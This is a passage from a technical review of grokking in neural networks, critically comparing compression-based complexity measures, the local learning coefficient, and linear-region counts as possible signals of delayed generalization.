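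The main plots use a tolerance of 1, which is generous. A network that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of about 4.7, and a loss of 1 corresponds to a 37% probability for the correct answer. The simplified network may therefore be much less confident than the original. DeMoss and colleagues found the same overall pattern with other tolerances, although stricter ones gave larger files. The file describes the simplified network, so its size is not an upper limit on the complexity of the original weights.

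### The rise and fall

DeMoss and colleagues applied the algorithm to one-layer transformers for addition and multiplication and two-layer transformers for subtraction and division, with six seeds per task. Complexity rose as the regularized networks memorized their training data and fell as they generalized. The unregularized networks never generalized, and their complexity rose and generally stayed high. The paper was published in *Physica D* in 2025, so it has firmer standing than most of the preprints in this field.

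Part of the rise in complexity probably comes from how it is measured. An untrained network gives all answers similar probabilities, as does a network whose weights are all zero, so the algorithm should be able to compress an untrained network into an almost empty file. This is no longer possible once the network fits its training data, whether by memorizing or otherwise. The later fall is more informative because training accuracy is perfect both before and after it.

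Even the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the network has a simpler structure. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, point to the *margin*, the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of a wrong answer. As the margin grows, the outputs can change more before any answer changes. In their feed-forward networks, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from 119 to 65 out of 128 between steps 11,000 and 20,000, but the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at 122. The networks could tolerate more damage, but their outputs still depended on nearly all directions.

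DeMoss and colleagues check the loss instead of accuracy, but a wide margin also limits how much compression raises the loss, so it could explain some of the fall in complexity they measured. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation for transformers. When Mehendale and Chopra applied the stricter test to a one-layer transformer, the number of directions needed per matrix fell from 27–53 before the transition to 8–13 afterwards.

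### Where the measure fails

The rise and fall in complexity appears only if the compression is good enough. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding without truncation, the compressed files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall did not appear for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone. A flat complexity curve may therefore mean only that the compression method failed to capture a regularity.

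Rounding works only if the weights can move a little without raising the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) examined the volume of the low-loss region around a solution in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, test accuracy rose dramatically and the training loss hardly changed, but the volume shrank. A smaller region should leave less room for rounding, so a network may become simpler in structure while its weights require more precision.

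Even the best estimates are large, which is why the bound on test error that DeMoss and colleagues computed guarantees nothing. Apart from small logarithmic terms, it is

test error ≤ training error + √(K / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so with 2,550 examples the bound is informative only if K is below about 5,100 bits. DeMoss and colleagues report files 30 to 40 times smaller than simpler methods give. Applied to a raw file of about 7 million bits, that leaves around 200,000 bits and makes the second term about 6.

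By this estimate, the file is still more than ten times as long as the lookup table. The measurements can therefore support the claim that the network's description becomes shorter, but not that it ends up shorter than the table.

### Does the fall come before the jump?

DeMoss and colleagues mark memorization and generalization on the complexity curve for their multiplication runs. Complexity peaks at memorization and is falling when the networks generalize. The fall may therefore begin before the grokking time, but they do not report a lead time or a false-alarm rate, or compare the start of the fall with the first rise in test accuracy. The curves are averaged over seeds, which blurs the order of events. The regularized networks also generalized by around step 1,000, so an early signal had little time to stand out.

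Truong measured a late fall in the embedding's rank. This does not refute the result of DeMoss and colleagues, because the size of the compressed file depends on all the matrices and on the precision of their entries.

Mehendale and Chopra's transformers all memorized the training data within 250 steps but reached 95% test accuracy anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The effective rank of the first feed-forward matrix fell most steeply about 900 steps after a run reached 95%, however late that was. In 28 of 29 runs, this compression started only after test accuracy had begun to rise. Since truncation accounts for much of the saving in file size, the compressed size may well also change during or shortly after the jump in test accuracy. The available evidence supports treating compressed size as a coincident measure.

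### Estimates from tiny programs

Programs such as bzip2 look for repetition and miss many other patterns. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, used a different estimate, based on the relation

K(x) ≈ −log₂ m(x),

where m(x) is the probability that a random program prints x. Researchers have simulated huge numbers of very small abstract computers and counted how often each small pattern of zeros and ones appears as output. A pattern that makes up one in 1,000 outputs gets a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that makes up one in a million gets about 20.

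These tables cover only small patterns, so the *block decomposition method* cuts a large matrix into blocks. Each distinct block contributes its complexity from the table plus log₂ n, where n is the number of times the block occurs. If a block has a complexity of 20 bits, sixteen copies of it contribute 24 bits in total, whereas sixteen different blocks of the same complexity contribute 320.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 48-layer transformer on half of the problems in arithmetic modulo 97, with five seeds. Before computing the complexity, they replaced each weight with its quartile within its layer, numbered 0 to 3. This removes the effect of the weights' overall scale. Complexity stayed high until step 1,000, dropped steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as the network generalized, and was lowest at step 100,000. A two-layer network showed the same pattern.

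In one control, networks trained on random labels kept a high complexity, so fitting the training data was not enough to lower it. In another, shuffling the weights of a network that had generalized returned its complexity almost to the initial level. Shuffling changes only the positions of the weights, so the low complexity must have come from their arrangement.

The details are less convincing, because Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they scored their four-valued blocks. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two-dimensional tables exist only for blocks of zeros and ones, up to 4 × 4. There are 65,536 possible 4 × 4 blocks of zeros and ones, but about 4.3 billion if each entry can take four values.

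Their preprint also contradicts itself. It describes the main network as having 48 layers in most places but 12 in one, and it mentions more than 1.5 billion parameters, although the stated dimensions imply about 150 million. Zhang and colleagues argue for a causal link because they find that the layers that simplify most are also the most important. But they also report that the intermediate layers simplify most and that most of these layers contribute almost nothing to the answer, which makes a causal link hard to accept.

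The introduction claims that complexity falls continuously while training and test accuracy are still flat, but in the main results it plateaus and then falls as the network generalizes. Effective rank and two kinds of entropy fell at the same time as the more elaborate block-based estimate, so that estimate gave no earlier signal.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues avoid the problem with the tables by writing each rounded weight in binary, so that 13 becomes 1101. They put the first digits of all weights into one matrix, the second digits into another, and so on, and estimate the complexity of each matrix separately. They report that this estimate tracks delayed generalization in grokking and rises when networks overfit. This makes it less likely that the fall in complexity is an artefact of one compression method, but it is not evidence that the estimate can predict grokking in advance.

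### Grokking compared with steady learning

All these experiments compare a network before and after it groks, so they don't show whether grokked networks are more compressible than other networks that generalize. Manning-Coe and colleagues addressed this by comparing grokked networks with networks that learned the same task steadily.

They measured compressibility by *pruning*, which sets the smallest weights in each layer to zero. If a is the test accuracy averaged over all pruning levels from 0 to 100%, compressibility is

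c = 1/(1 − a).

A network that answers perfectly until it has lost 80% of its weights, and then gets everything wrong, has a compressibility of 5. Because the formula uses test accuracy, compressibility cannot signal grokking before test accuracy starts to rise. A network at chance level on 113 possible answers scores about 1.01, however simple its weights are.

On modular addition, grokked and steadily trained networks learned the same Fourier features, but the steadily trained ones could be more compressible. Among the steadily trained networks, smaller starting weights led to higher compressibility but also a higher final training loss. Among the grokked networks, the scale of the starting weights made no significant difference. With ten times the usual weight decay, Manning-Coe and colleagues could remove 95% of the weights from some networks while losing only 5% in accuracy. They describe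 this as five times the compression achieved in grokking.

Steady learning does not always give this advantage in compressibility. The advantage disappeared when the number of examples per training step rose from 64 to 200, and a task with magnetic spins showed no clear relation between starting weights and compressibility. The most compressible networks had also lost almost all their Fourier structure, and a further 30% increase in weight decay prevented learning. Compressibility was unrelated to test loss and to the local learning coefficient, another measure of complexity. A second pruning method, which removes the weights with the least influence on the output, led to the conclusion that "a grokked model is not necessarily a more compressed model".

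During training on modular addition, compressibility peaked just after the plateau ended and then declined. The peak was 67% above the final level in networks that grokked and 50% above it in networks that learned steadily. The neurons kept concentrating on single frequencies as compressibility declined, so the networks were easiest to prune before their Fourier structure had fully developed.

These findings are compatible with those of DeMoss and colleagues, because a network that generalizes can be simpler than it was while memorizing and still be more complex than a steadily trained network. Compressibility is then a sign of generalization, whether or not the generalization was delayed.

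### Does compression cause grokking?

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. As support, they present a training method that encourages simple networks and leads to grokking. It has three parts:

- a penalty on *spectral entropy*, the logarithm of effective rank, which favours matrices that use few directions;
- random noise, added to every weight each time the network computes its answers;
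- weight decay with the usual strength of 1.

Weight decay reduces a weight's range and the noise makes its precision coarser, so both limit how much information the weight can hold. In a simplified model, a weight that ranges from 0 to λ with a precision of δ holds log₂(λ/δ) bits. With a range of 1 and a precision of 0.01, that is 6.6 bits. Halving the range or doubling the noise removes one bit.

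The experiment does not isolate the effect of the entropy penalty. Weight decay alone also led to grokking, and DeMoss and colleagues report no runs with only the penalty. Networks trained with this method had the smallest files, as expected, because the method trains them to have the properties that the compression algorithm exploits. The penalty makes truncation easier, and the noise makes rounding easier.

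The nuclear-norm experiments of Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues are less confounded in this respect, because the penalty replaced weight decay. But if low rank itself triggered grokking, imposing it from the start should make the network grok sooner.

Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a matrix throughout training to see how this affected grokking. They capped the rank by writing the matrix as a product of two smaller ones. Factoring a matrix this way also changes how fast the network learns, so they compared the capped networks with networks that used a full-rank product. Limiting the first feed-forward matrix to rank 32, 24 or 16 never lowered the average grokking time, although the finished solution needs at most 13 directions. Limiting the rank of the embedding prevented 15 of 20 runs from grokking. In the feed-forward network, compressing the first layer with a nuclear-norm penalty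 before the transition delayed grokking.

If Mehendale and Chopra had compared the capped networks with ordinary ones, low rank would have seemed to speed up grokking, as Li's less controlled experiment with low-rank decay had suggested. They conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause.

Their experiments support this conclusion for rank, but a network may need extra directions during training to reach a solution that later fits into a few. A cap on rank would then slow the search for that solution, even if gradual pressure towards simplicity helped. Rank is also only one component of description length, and none of these experiments varied weight precision alone.

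## What does the local learning coefficient do across the transition?

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures how fast the room to change or round a network's weights shrinks as the allowed increase in loss goes to zero. It comes from *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same outputs. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced the LLC and a way to estimate it in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, first released in 2023.

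### How fast the volume shrinks

Take a solution w* and all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. Let V(ε) be the volume of this set. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. (Earlier sections used the same letter for weight decay and for eigenvalues.) The constant c depends on the scale of the loss, and the whole number m, the *multiplicity*, adds at most a logarithmic correction. In the simplest cases m is 1:

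| Extra loss | Weights with extra loss up to ε | Size of this set | λ | Shrinkage when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Interval from −√ε to √ε | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| w⁴ | Interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 3.2-fold |
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc of radius √ε | πε | 1 | 100-fold |
| w₁², with w₂ free between 0 and 1 | Strip of width 2√ε | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 10-fold |

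A small λ means that many weight settings remain nearly as good as the solution even at a very strict tolerance, so the weights can be specified less precisely. λ does not measure steepness, because multiplying the loss by 100 makes the valley steeper but changes only c.

When the loss curves upward in every direction, as in the first and third rows, each weight contributes 1/2 and λ is half the number of weights. Classical statistics uses this value to measure complexity, but it is wrong for neural networks because some changes to their weights don't affect their outputs. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by u·v and the correct output is always zero. The loss is then proportional to (uv)², which is zero whenever u or v is zero. The perfect solutions form two crossing lines. At the crossing, λ is 1/2, although half the number of weights is 1. The crossing raises only the multiplicity,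 to 2.

A solution with a lower LLC does not necessarily have a larger low-loss region at a given loss tolerance ε. Suppose the region's volume is ε² around one solution and 0.01ε around another. The second has the lower LLC, but its volume is ten times smaller at ε = 0.1 and ten times larger at ε = 0.001. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found that the low-loss region shrank as networks generalized. This does not rule out a fall in the LLC.

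### Which solution a Bayesian learner prefers

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability, the *posterior*, that depends on how well those weights fit the data. The probability of a whole region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's *free energy*:

F ≈ n × loss + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, and the loss is the average per example at the solution. The formula omits terms that grow more slowly than log n.

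If two solutions fit the data equally well, the loss terms cancel, and the solution with the lower LLC is more probable by a factor of n raised to the difference in their LLCs. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 10, this factor is 10^30.

A better fit can outweigh a higher LLC if there is enough data. Suppose the simpler solution has an LLC lower by 10 but a loss higher by 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 50 to its free energy and the lower LLC subtracts 69, so the simpler solution is preferred. With 2,000 examples, the loss adds 100 and the LLC subtracts 76, so the more complex solution is preferred. The preferred solution can thus switch abruptly as the amount of data grows.

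Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. The posterior favours a general solution over the memorizing one if it fits the training data equally well and has a lower LLC.

### A preference is not a waiting time

The switch in the Bayesian theory happens as n grows, but n stays fixed throughout a grokking run. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat which solution the posterior favours and when training reaches it as separate questions. The free energy is relevant only to the first question.

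One argument for connecting the two is that training on small random batches adds noise to each step, and under some conditions the noise makes the weights vary roughly as if they were drawn from a posterior. But Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, which removes this noise, and their network still grokked.

In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, the starting weights also change the delay but not the final solution, so the solution's LLC stays the same. When the reliable feature starts with a very small contribution θ₀, the delay grows in proportion to log(1/θ₀). In one of their settings, with 400 examples, 360 noise features, a signal strength of 0.01 and no weight decay, their formula implies that a tenfold smaller θ₀ lengthens the delay by about 1,150 units of training time. The formula does not involve a learning coefficient.

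### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly for a network with thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights near w* and compute

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

The sampling probability is proportional to e^(−nβ × loss), which favours weights with a low loss. A larger *inverse temperature* β favours them more strongly. For an extra loss of w², the samples follow a bell curve and their average extra loss is 1/(2nβ), so the formula gives exactly 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so it gives 1/4.

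In Watanabe's theory, β = 1/log n. With 1,000 examples, nβ is about 145, so if the samples' average loss is 0.5 higher than the loss at w*, the estimate is about 72. As n grows, the samples move closer to the minimum, where the volume law becomes accurate.

Drawing the samples requires *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting at w*, each step changes the weights by

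−(η/2) × [nβ × gradient of the loss + γ(w − w*)] + random noise with variance η.

The gradient, computed on a random batch of examples, pulls the weights towards lower loss. The noise spreads them out, and the γ term pulls them back towards w* so that they do not drift to a different solution. The researcher discards the first steps, called the *burn-in*, and averages the loss over the rest.

Cullen and colleagues used a step size η of 0.0001, γ = 5 and three sampling chains, each with 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws. They set nβ to 30, whereas Watanabe's choice would give about 160 for the 1,124 training pairs in their main experiment. Their samples therefore ranged over weights with considerably higher loss.

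These settings affect the result. Suppose that the loss is quadratic near w*, with second derivative h along some direction. Working through the formulas, that direction contributes

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, a direction with h = 10 contributes 0.49, close to the full 1/2, but one with h = 0.01 contributes only 0.03. In theory both should count equally. The estimate can therefore fall because the loss has become flatter, even if λ has not changed. Cullen and colleagues keep the sampler's settings fixed across runs and rely on comparisons between estimates rather than their absolute values.

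The estimator can also fail when w* is not a minimum, because the sampler may move to weights with a lower loss. If the loss at w* is 0.30 and the samples average 0.25, an nβ of 145 gives an estimate of about −7, although a true LLC is never negative. This is a particular problem for grokking because the most interesting measurements come from the middle of training. Even a fully trained network may not be at a minimum of the training loss, since weight decay holds it where the loss gradient balances the shrinkage of the weights.

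### Memorizing and generalizing networks

In a hackathon project, *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) tested the estimator on one-layer networks trained on addition modulo a prime p. For networks that had generalized, the estimate was close to 8p, averaged over five runs for each prime. To study memorization, they trained the same architecture on a random commutative operation, whose answers follow no other rule. The estimate was then close to 0.8p² plus a constant, and the coefficient 0.8 matched the fraction of all pairs used for training.

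| p | Generalizing, 8p | Memorizing, 0.8p² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 | 200 | 500 |
| 53 | 424 | 2,247 |

One would expect this pattern from a rule and a lookup table. The entry for memorization at p = 53 is an extrapolation, because Panickssery and Vaintrob trust the quadratic fit only up to p = 25. Larger tables were too hard for their networks to memorize completely. The comparison also involves two different tasks, so it does not show that a single network's LLC falls when the network groks.

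If the values for p = 25 did apply to two solutions of the same task, with 500 training pairs and equal losses, the general solution would be about 10^810 times more probable under the posterior. A long plateau would still be possible, because these odds don't measure how quickly training can move between the solutions.

The learning coefficient's growth with p is better established than its exact values. Panickssery and Vaintrob expected 4p for the simplest possible circuit. Their estimate is twice that, and they suggest the reason may be that solutions need at least two circuits. But they write the volume law with the exponent d/2 and call d the learning coefficient, so d is twice λ. If 4p is a value of d, the expected λ is 2p, and the estimate is four times the expected value instead of twice.

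For p = 53, different runs learned between four and seven circuits, each using one frequency, yet the estimates stayed within about 10% of each other. The crossing lines in the u·v example suggest why. If any one of several circuits is enough, the good solutions form several intersecting sets, and λ where they cross can be the same as on one set alone. Panickssery and Vaintrob caution that this account is too simple, because networks with several circuits reach a better loss than it implies. They also expect the result to hold only for a middle range of regularization.

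### Formulas for a network that squares its inputs

Cullen and colleagues derived the LLC for a two-layer network whose hidden neurons square their inputs. For addition modulo p, each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Doubling all its input weights quadruples its activity, so dividing its output weights by four leaves the network's answers unchanged. Each neuron therefore has 3p weights but can change the answers in only 3p − 1 independent ways. If the network has K neurons and no other redundancy, and K is not too large, the LLC after generalization is

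λ = ½K(3p − 1).

For the memorizing solution, they assume that the input weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights learn. The LLC then lies between

½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

These formulas do not establish that grokking moves from a solution with a higher LLC to one with a lower LLC, as Cullen and colleagues describe it. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the LLC rises from between 2,800 and 27,100 for memorization to about 80,900 after generalization. The formulas give this increase because only the generalization formula includes the input weights. A fair comparison would let all weights vary at both solutions.

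The value after generalization is only 0.6% below half the number of weights, so the formula describes a network with almost no redundancy. Cullen and colleagues call this a reference value that a trained network may fall below. If many neurons duplicate each other, K becomes the number of distinct neurons. λ would fall below the upper limit for memorization only if K were at most 343, and below the lower limit only if K were at most 35.

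Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC estimate grew in proportion to both p and K, and they infer that a wider network is not just a small one with unused neurons added. But Panickssery and Vaintrob found only slightly higher estimates in larger networks. The two studies used different networks and sampler settings, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear, but an LLC threshold from one architecture may not work for another.

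### From the coefficient to bits

The LLC has a direct link to description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, calculate the cost of stating a network to someone who already knows its architecture. This cost is the logarithm of

total volume of possible weights / volume of weights that are nearly as good.

If the nearly-as-good weights fill 1/1,000 of the total, stating one of them takes about 10 bits. A stricter tolerance makes the data cheaper to encode but leaves less volume, so the network costs more. The best compromise is a tolerance proportional to 1/n. Putting this into the volume law gives a total cost, beyond what someone who knew the true distribution of the data would need, of

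λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

For a model without redundancy, the leading term is half the number of weights times log n. The result assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

If the value of 8p also held for the standard experiment, with p = 113 and 2,550 training pairs, the leading term would be roughly 10,200 bits. A lookup table takes 17,400 bits, and the files of DeMoss and colleagues took around 200,000. Practical compression may therefore be far from the limit, but this estimate does not prove that a file of about 10,200 bits exists, because the bounded term could be large with so little data.

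Urdshals and colleagues also give an informal argument about rounding. If a network has d weights and can tolerate an extra loss of ε, the number of bits needed per weight should be about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

The argument compares the volume of one rounding cell with the volume of the low-loss region, but a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the region. In the strip from the table above, λ/d is 1/4, but rounding both weights equally finely requires cells no wider than the strip. That takes about ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, twice the predicted number. Experiments are needed to find the actual relationship.

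They tested it on models of up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models with versions saved throughout training. For each version, they found the smallest number of rounding intervals that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect straight line).

This is encouraging evidence that the estimates reflect something real in large networks, but some details weaken it. The fits leave out part of the training run. Both quantities rose during training, so anything else that grew steadily would also have correlated with them. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, but Urdshals and colleagues report linearity for bits in their introduction and for the intervals themselves in their results.

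Language models of this kind have no delayed jump from memorization to generalization, so the experiment does not show what happens in grokking. If the link between compressibility and the LLC also holds there, the LLC should fall at about the same time as the compressed size, which on the available evidence is around the jump in test accuracy. Manning-Coe and colleagues found no relation between compressibility and the LLC, but they pruned weights instead of rounding them, so their result does not settle whether the link holds.

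### Does the estimate change before test accuracy?

Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC during training. To keep the sampler from moving toward lower loss, they restricted it to directions perpendicular to the gradient at its starting point. They call this an ad hoc extension of the method, and they say the estimate has no exact theoretical value and is more sensitive to the sampler's settings. With those settings fixed, however, the LLC curves looked similar from run to run.

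The estimates used only training data but correlated closely with the test loss. They changed as the training loss levelled off and the test loss fell, though Panickssery and Vaintrob do not claim that the LLC changed first. A commenter on the post questioned whether the LLC marked the transition at all. The test loss rose over the first five saved networks and then fell sharply, but the commenter could not find the start of generalization in the LLC curve. The estimate only began to climb more steeply, which the falling training loss could explain. The estimate rises when the loss at w* falls further than the loss of the samples around it, whatever the network has learned.

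In the larger experiment, Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on 40% of the pairs for p = 53, with a weight decay of 0.00001, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The networks soon fitted their training data. The LLC then rose to a peak and declined while test accuracy increased sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The pattern also appeared with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays.

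According to the paper, the peak came before the transition to generalization. This is the strongest evidence in either study that the LLC changes first, but Cullen and colleagues give no lead time, and averaging over seeds makes the order of events less clear. They also write that the LLC closely mirrors the test loss. If so, its peak may come before the rise in accuracy only because the test loss changes direction before accuracy rises.

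Like a plateau, a peak can be recognized only in hindsight. Cullen and colleagues do not test the peak as an alarm or report a false-alarm rate, so it is unknown whether the LLC would also peak and decline in a network that never generalizes. Until someone measures this run by run, the LLC's decline is best treated as coinciding with the transition, though the peak may come earlier by an unmeasured amount.

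Cullen and colleagues also tracked a simpler quantity, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss over all weights, which measures average curvature. They estimated it with the *Hutchinson trace*, which averages the curvature along 100 random directions. The sum and the LLC peaked together before the transition and then fell together. The sampler's settings may partly explain this agreement, because directions with little curvature contribute to the LLC estimate almost in proportion to their curvature.

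The LLC and the curvature separated only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the curvature began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while the loss became steeper in the directions that mattered. This steepening would hardly change the LLC estimate. If the curvature h in one direction rises from 10 to 20, the total curvature grows by 10, but that direction's contribution to the LLC rises by less than 0.01. The LLC therefore adds information about the finished solution but doesn't signal the transition earlier than the curvature does.

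Cullen and colleagues also asked whether the height of the peak is related to the length of the delay. They measured the severity of grokking as the gap between training and test accuracy, averaged over the run. A network that fits its training data from the start, and whose test accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through, scores 0.5. Higher learning rates led to both lower severity and lower LLC peaks. This does not show that the peak predicts the delay, because the learning rate may affect each separately. Any run whose final test accuracy is below 95% scores zero, so a network that never generalizes gets the same score as one that generalizes without delay.

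Outside grokking, researchers have used the LLC to divide training into stages. According to Cullen and colleagues, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues found in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (first released in 2024) that changes in the LLC of small language models corresponded to the appearance of new linguistic abilities. They also used LLC curves to study when particular circuits begin to form. Such a correspondence can show that a network is reorganizing, but not that the LLC changes before the new ability appears.

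## How do the network's linear regions change?

The local learning coefficient depends on how the loss changes as the weights change. Other measures are computed by varying the input while the weights stay fixed. They describe how complicated the network's function is near the data.

### A patchwork of linear maps

Many networks use *ReLU* neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and a constant called the *bias*. Each neuron outputs this sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The inputs where the sum is zero form the neuron's *boundary*.

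Suppose that the inputs are points (x, y) in the plane and that the network has two neurons,

A = max(0, x − 1) and B = max(0, y − 2),

with the output 2A + B. The boundaries are the lines x = 1 and y = 2. They divide the plane into four regions, each with its own formula:

| | x below 1 | x above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y above 2 | y − 2 | 2x + y − 4 |
| y below 2 | 0 | 2x − 2 |

Inside a region, the output changes at a constant rate along any given direction. At a boundary, the rate changes, but the output does not jump.

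A neuron in a second layer has a bent boundary. For C = max(0, 2A + B − 2), the boundary runs up the line x = 2, turns at (2, 2), slopes to (1, 4), and continues left along y = 4. Each new layer can therefore cut the existing regions into smaller ones. A ReLU network of any depth is a continuous piecewise linear function, called a *spline*, and its division of the input space into *linear regions* is called its *spline partition*.

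The network is simple near a given input if the linear region around that input is large. Counting regions soon becomes impractical. In the plane, 10 lines can create 56 regions and 100 lines can create 5,051, and images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which allow far more regions.

### Counting boundaries near an input

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, therefore count boundaries instead of regions. Their *local complexity* is the number of neuron boundaries that cut through a small neighbourhood of an input. They estimate it as follows:

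1. They choose P random perpendicular directions and place two points on each, at a distance r on either side of the input. These 2P points form a frame around it. The usual settings are P = 25 and r = 0.005.
2. They compute the weighted sum of every first-layer neuron at each point of the frame. If a neuron's sum is positive at some points and negative at others, its boundary cuts through the frame and adds one to the count.
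3. They pass the frame through the layer and repeat the count in the next one.
4. They average the results over many inputs, typically about 1,000.

In the example above, the input (1.2, 3) and a frame along the two axes with r = 0.5 give the four points (1.7, 3), (0.7, 3), (1.2, 3.5) and (1.2, 2.5). The sum for A is negative at the second point and positive at the others, so A counts. The sum for B is positive at all four points, so B does not count. The sum for C is 0.4 at the first point and negative at the others, so C also counts, and the local complexity is 2. With r = 0.1 it would be 0, so values are comparable only if the radius is the same.

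The procedure needs no labels or knowledge of the task. It also does not simply track the weight norm, since doubling all the weights in a network without biases would leave every boundary in place.

The count is exact for the first layer. In deeper layers, the neighbourhood may have bent, so the frame no longer outlines it properly. Humayun and colleagues measured this distortion in a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. It grew almost exponentially with depth for large radii but stayed low for radii up to 0.014. They also compared their estimate with SplineCam, which computes linear regions exactly, at 20 points during the training of a three-layer network. Both methods showed the same pattern of rises and falls.

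### Fall, rise, fall

In most of the experiments, local complexity fell, rose until the network fitted its training data, then fell again. The first fall depends on the starting weights and did not occur when Humayun and colleagues multiplied those weights by eight to delay generalization.

During the final fall, boundaries moved away from both training and test examples. The count around random points also fell, so the boundaries had not simply spread out. Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to draw the regions on flat slices through the input space and found that the boundaries had gathered near the *decision boundary*, where the network switches from one answer to another. They call this process *region migration*. In one network at step 95,381, two patches near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two patches of the same area farther away contained about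 32,000 and 33,000.

They interpret it as the network becoming smooth around the examples and changing its answer more sharply between classes. They propose that it explains grokking and write that the final fall always comes before the delayed improvement. But two different kinds of improvement occurred in these experiments.

### Two kinds of delay

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly to make the network answer wrongly. Humayun and colleagues made such examples from the test data with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss while limiting the change to each pixel. The limit, ε, ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.03 is about eight of the 255 steps between black and white.

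They found that networks often began to withstand these attacks long after their ordinary test accuracy had levelled off. They call this *delayed robustness* and count it as a form of grokking. Many of these networks did not grok by the usual definition, which concerns accuracy on unseen, unaltered examples.

| Network and data | Ordinary test accuracy | Final fall in local complexity | Accuracy under attack |
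|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, 1,000 MNIST digits | Peaks during the first fall | Starts around step 10,000 | Starts to rise around step 10,000 |
| Same network, starting weights multiplied by eight | Rises late | Starts before the late rise | Also rises late, with repeated peaks |
| ResNet18 (an 18-layer image network), CIFAR-10 | Converges early | Starts after test accuracy has converged | Starts to rise after step 10,000 and nearly reaches test accuracy by step 200,000 |
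| Transformer, modular addition | Rises late | Occurs during grokking | Also rises late |

The MNIST networks used a weight decay of 0.01, and the CIFAR-10 networks used none.

On CIFAR-10, the final fall tracks robustness. It cannot predict generalization, which has already happened by then. Only the network with enlarged starting weights and the transformer are relevant to grokking in the usual sense. Humayun and colleagues give plots for these two but no lead times. They describe the transformer's boundaries as migrating "during grokking", which suggests that the measure changes at the same time as grokking, not before it. The transformer used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so it has no exact linear regions, although counting sign changes still works.

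Humayun and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST digits with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. Local complexity rose for longer when a network had more digits to memorize, but the final fall still followed. Treating this fall as a sign of grokking would therefore cause false alarms in networks that can never generalize. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

The effect of weight decay is unclear. In modular addition, stronger weight decay usually shortens the delay before generalization. Humayun and colleagues report that increasing weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed robustness on MNIST, and elsewhere that weight decay can delay or hasten region migration, depending on the amount. Region migration happened earlier in wider networks and with larger, correctly labeled training sets.

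### Batch normalization

*Batch normalization*, a standard component of image networks, takes each neuron's weighted sum, subtracts its average over the current batch of examples, and divides by its spread. Subtracting the average moves the neuron's boundary into the middle of the data, where its average squared distance to the examples is the smallest of any boundary with the same orientation. The network can then learn to shift the boundary from there.

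Batch normalization should work against region migration, and it did when Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Local complexity was higher, the first fall disappeared and the final fall became weaker. The network no longer showed delayed robustness. In a ResNet18 trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising.

Humayun and colleagues write that batch normalization removes grokking, although they allow in their summary of the experiments that it may only delay grokking considerably. They compared accuracy under adversarial attack, so the results do not show whether batch normalization also prevents a delayed rise in ordinary test accuracy. Since most modern image networks use batch normalization, the title's claim that deep networks "always grok" does not apply to them.

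### Why fewer boundaries might mean more robustness

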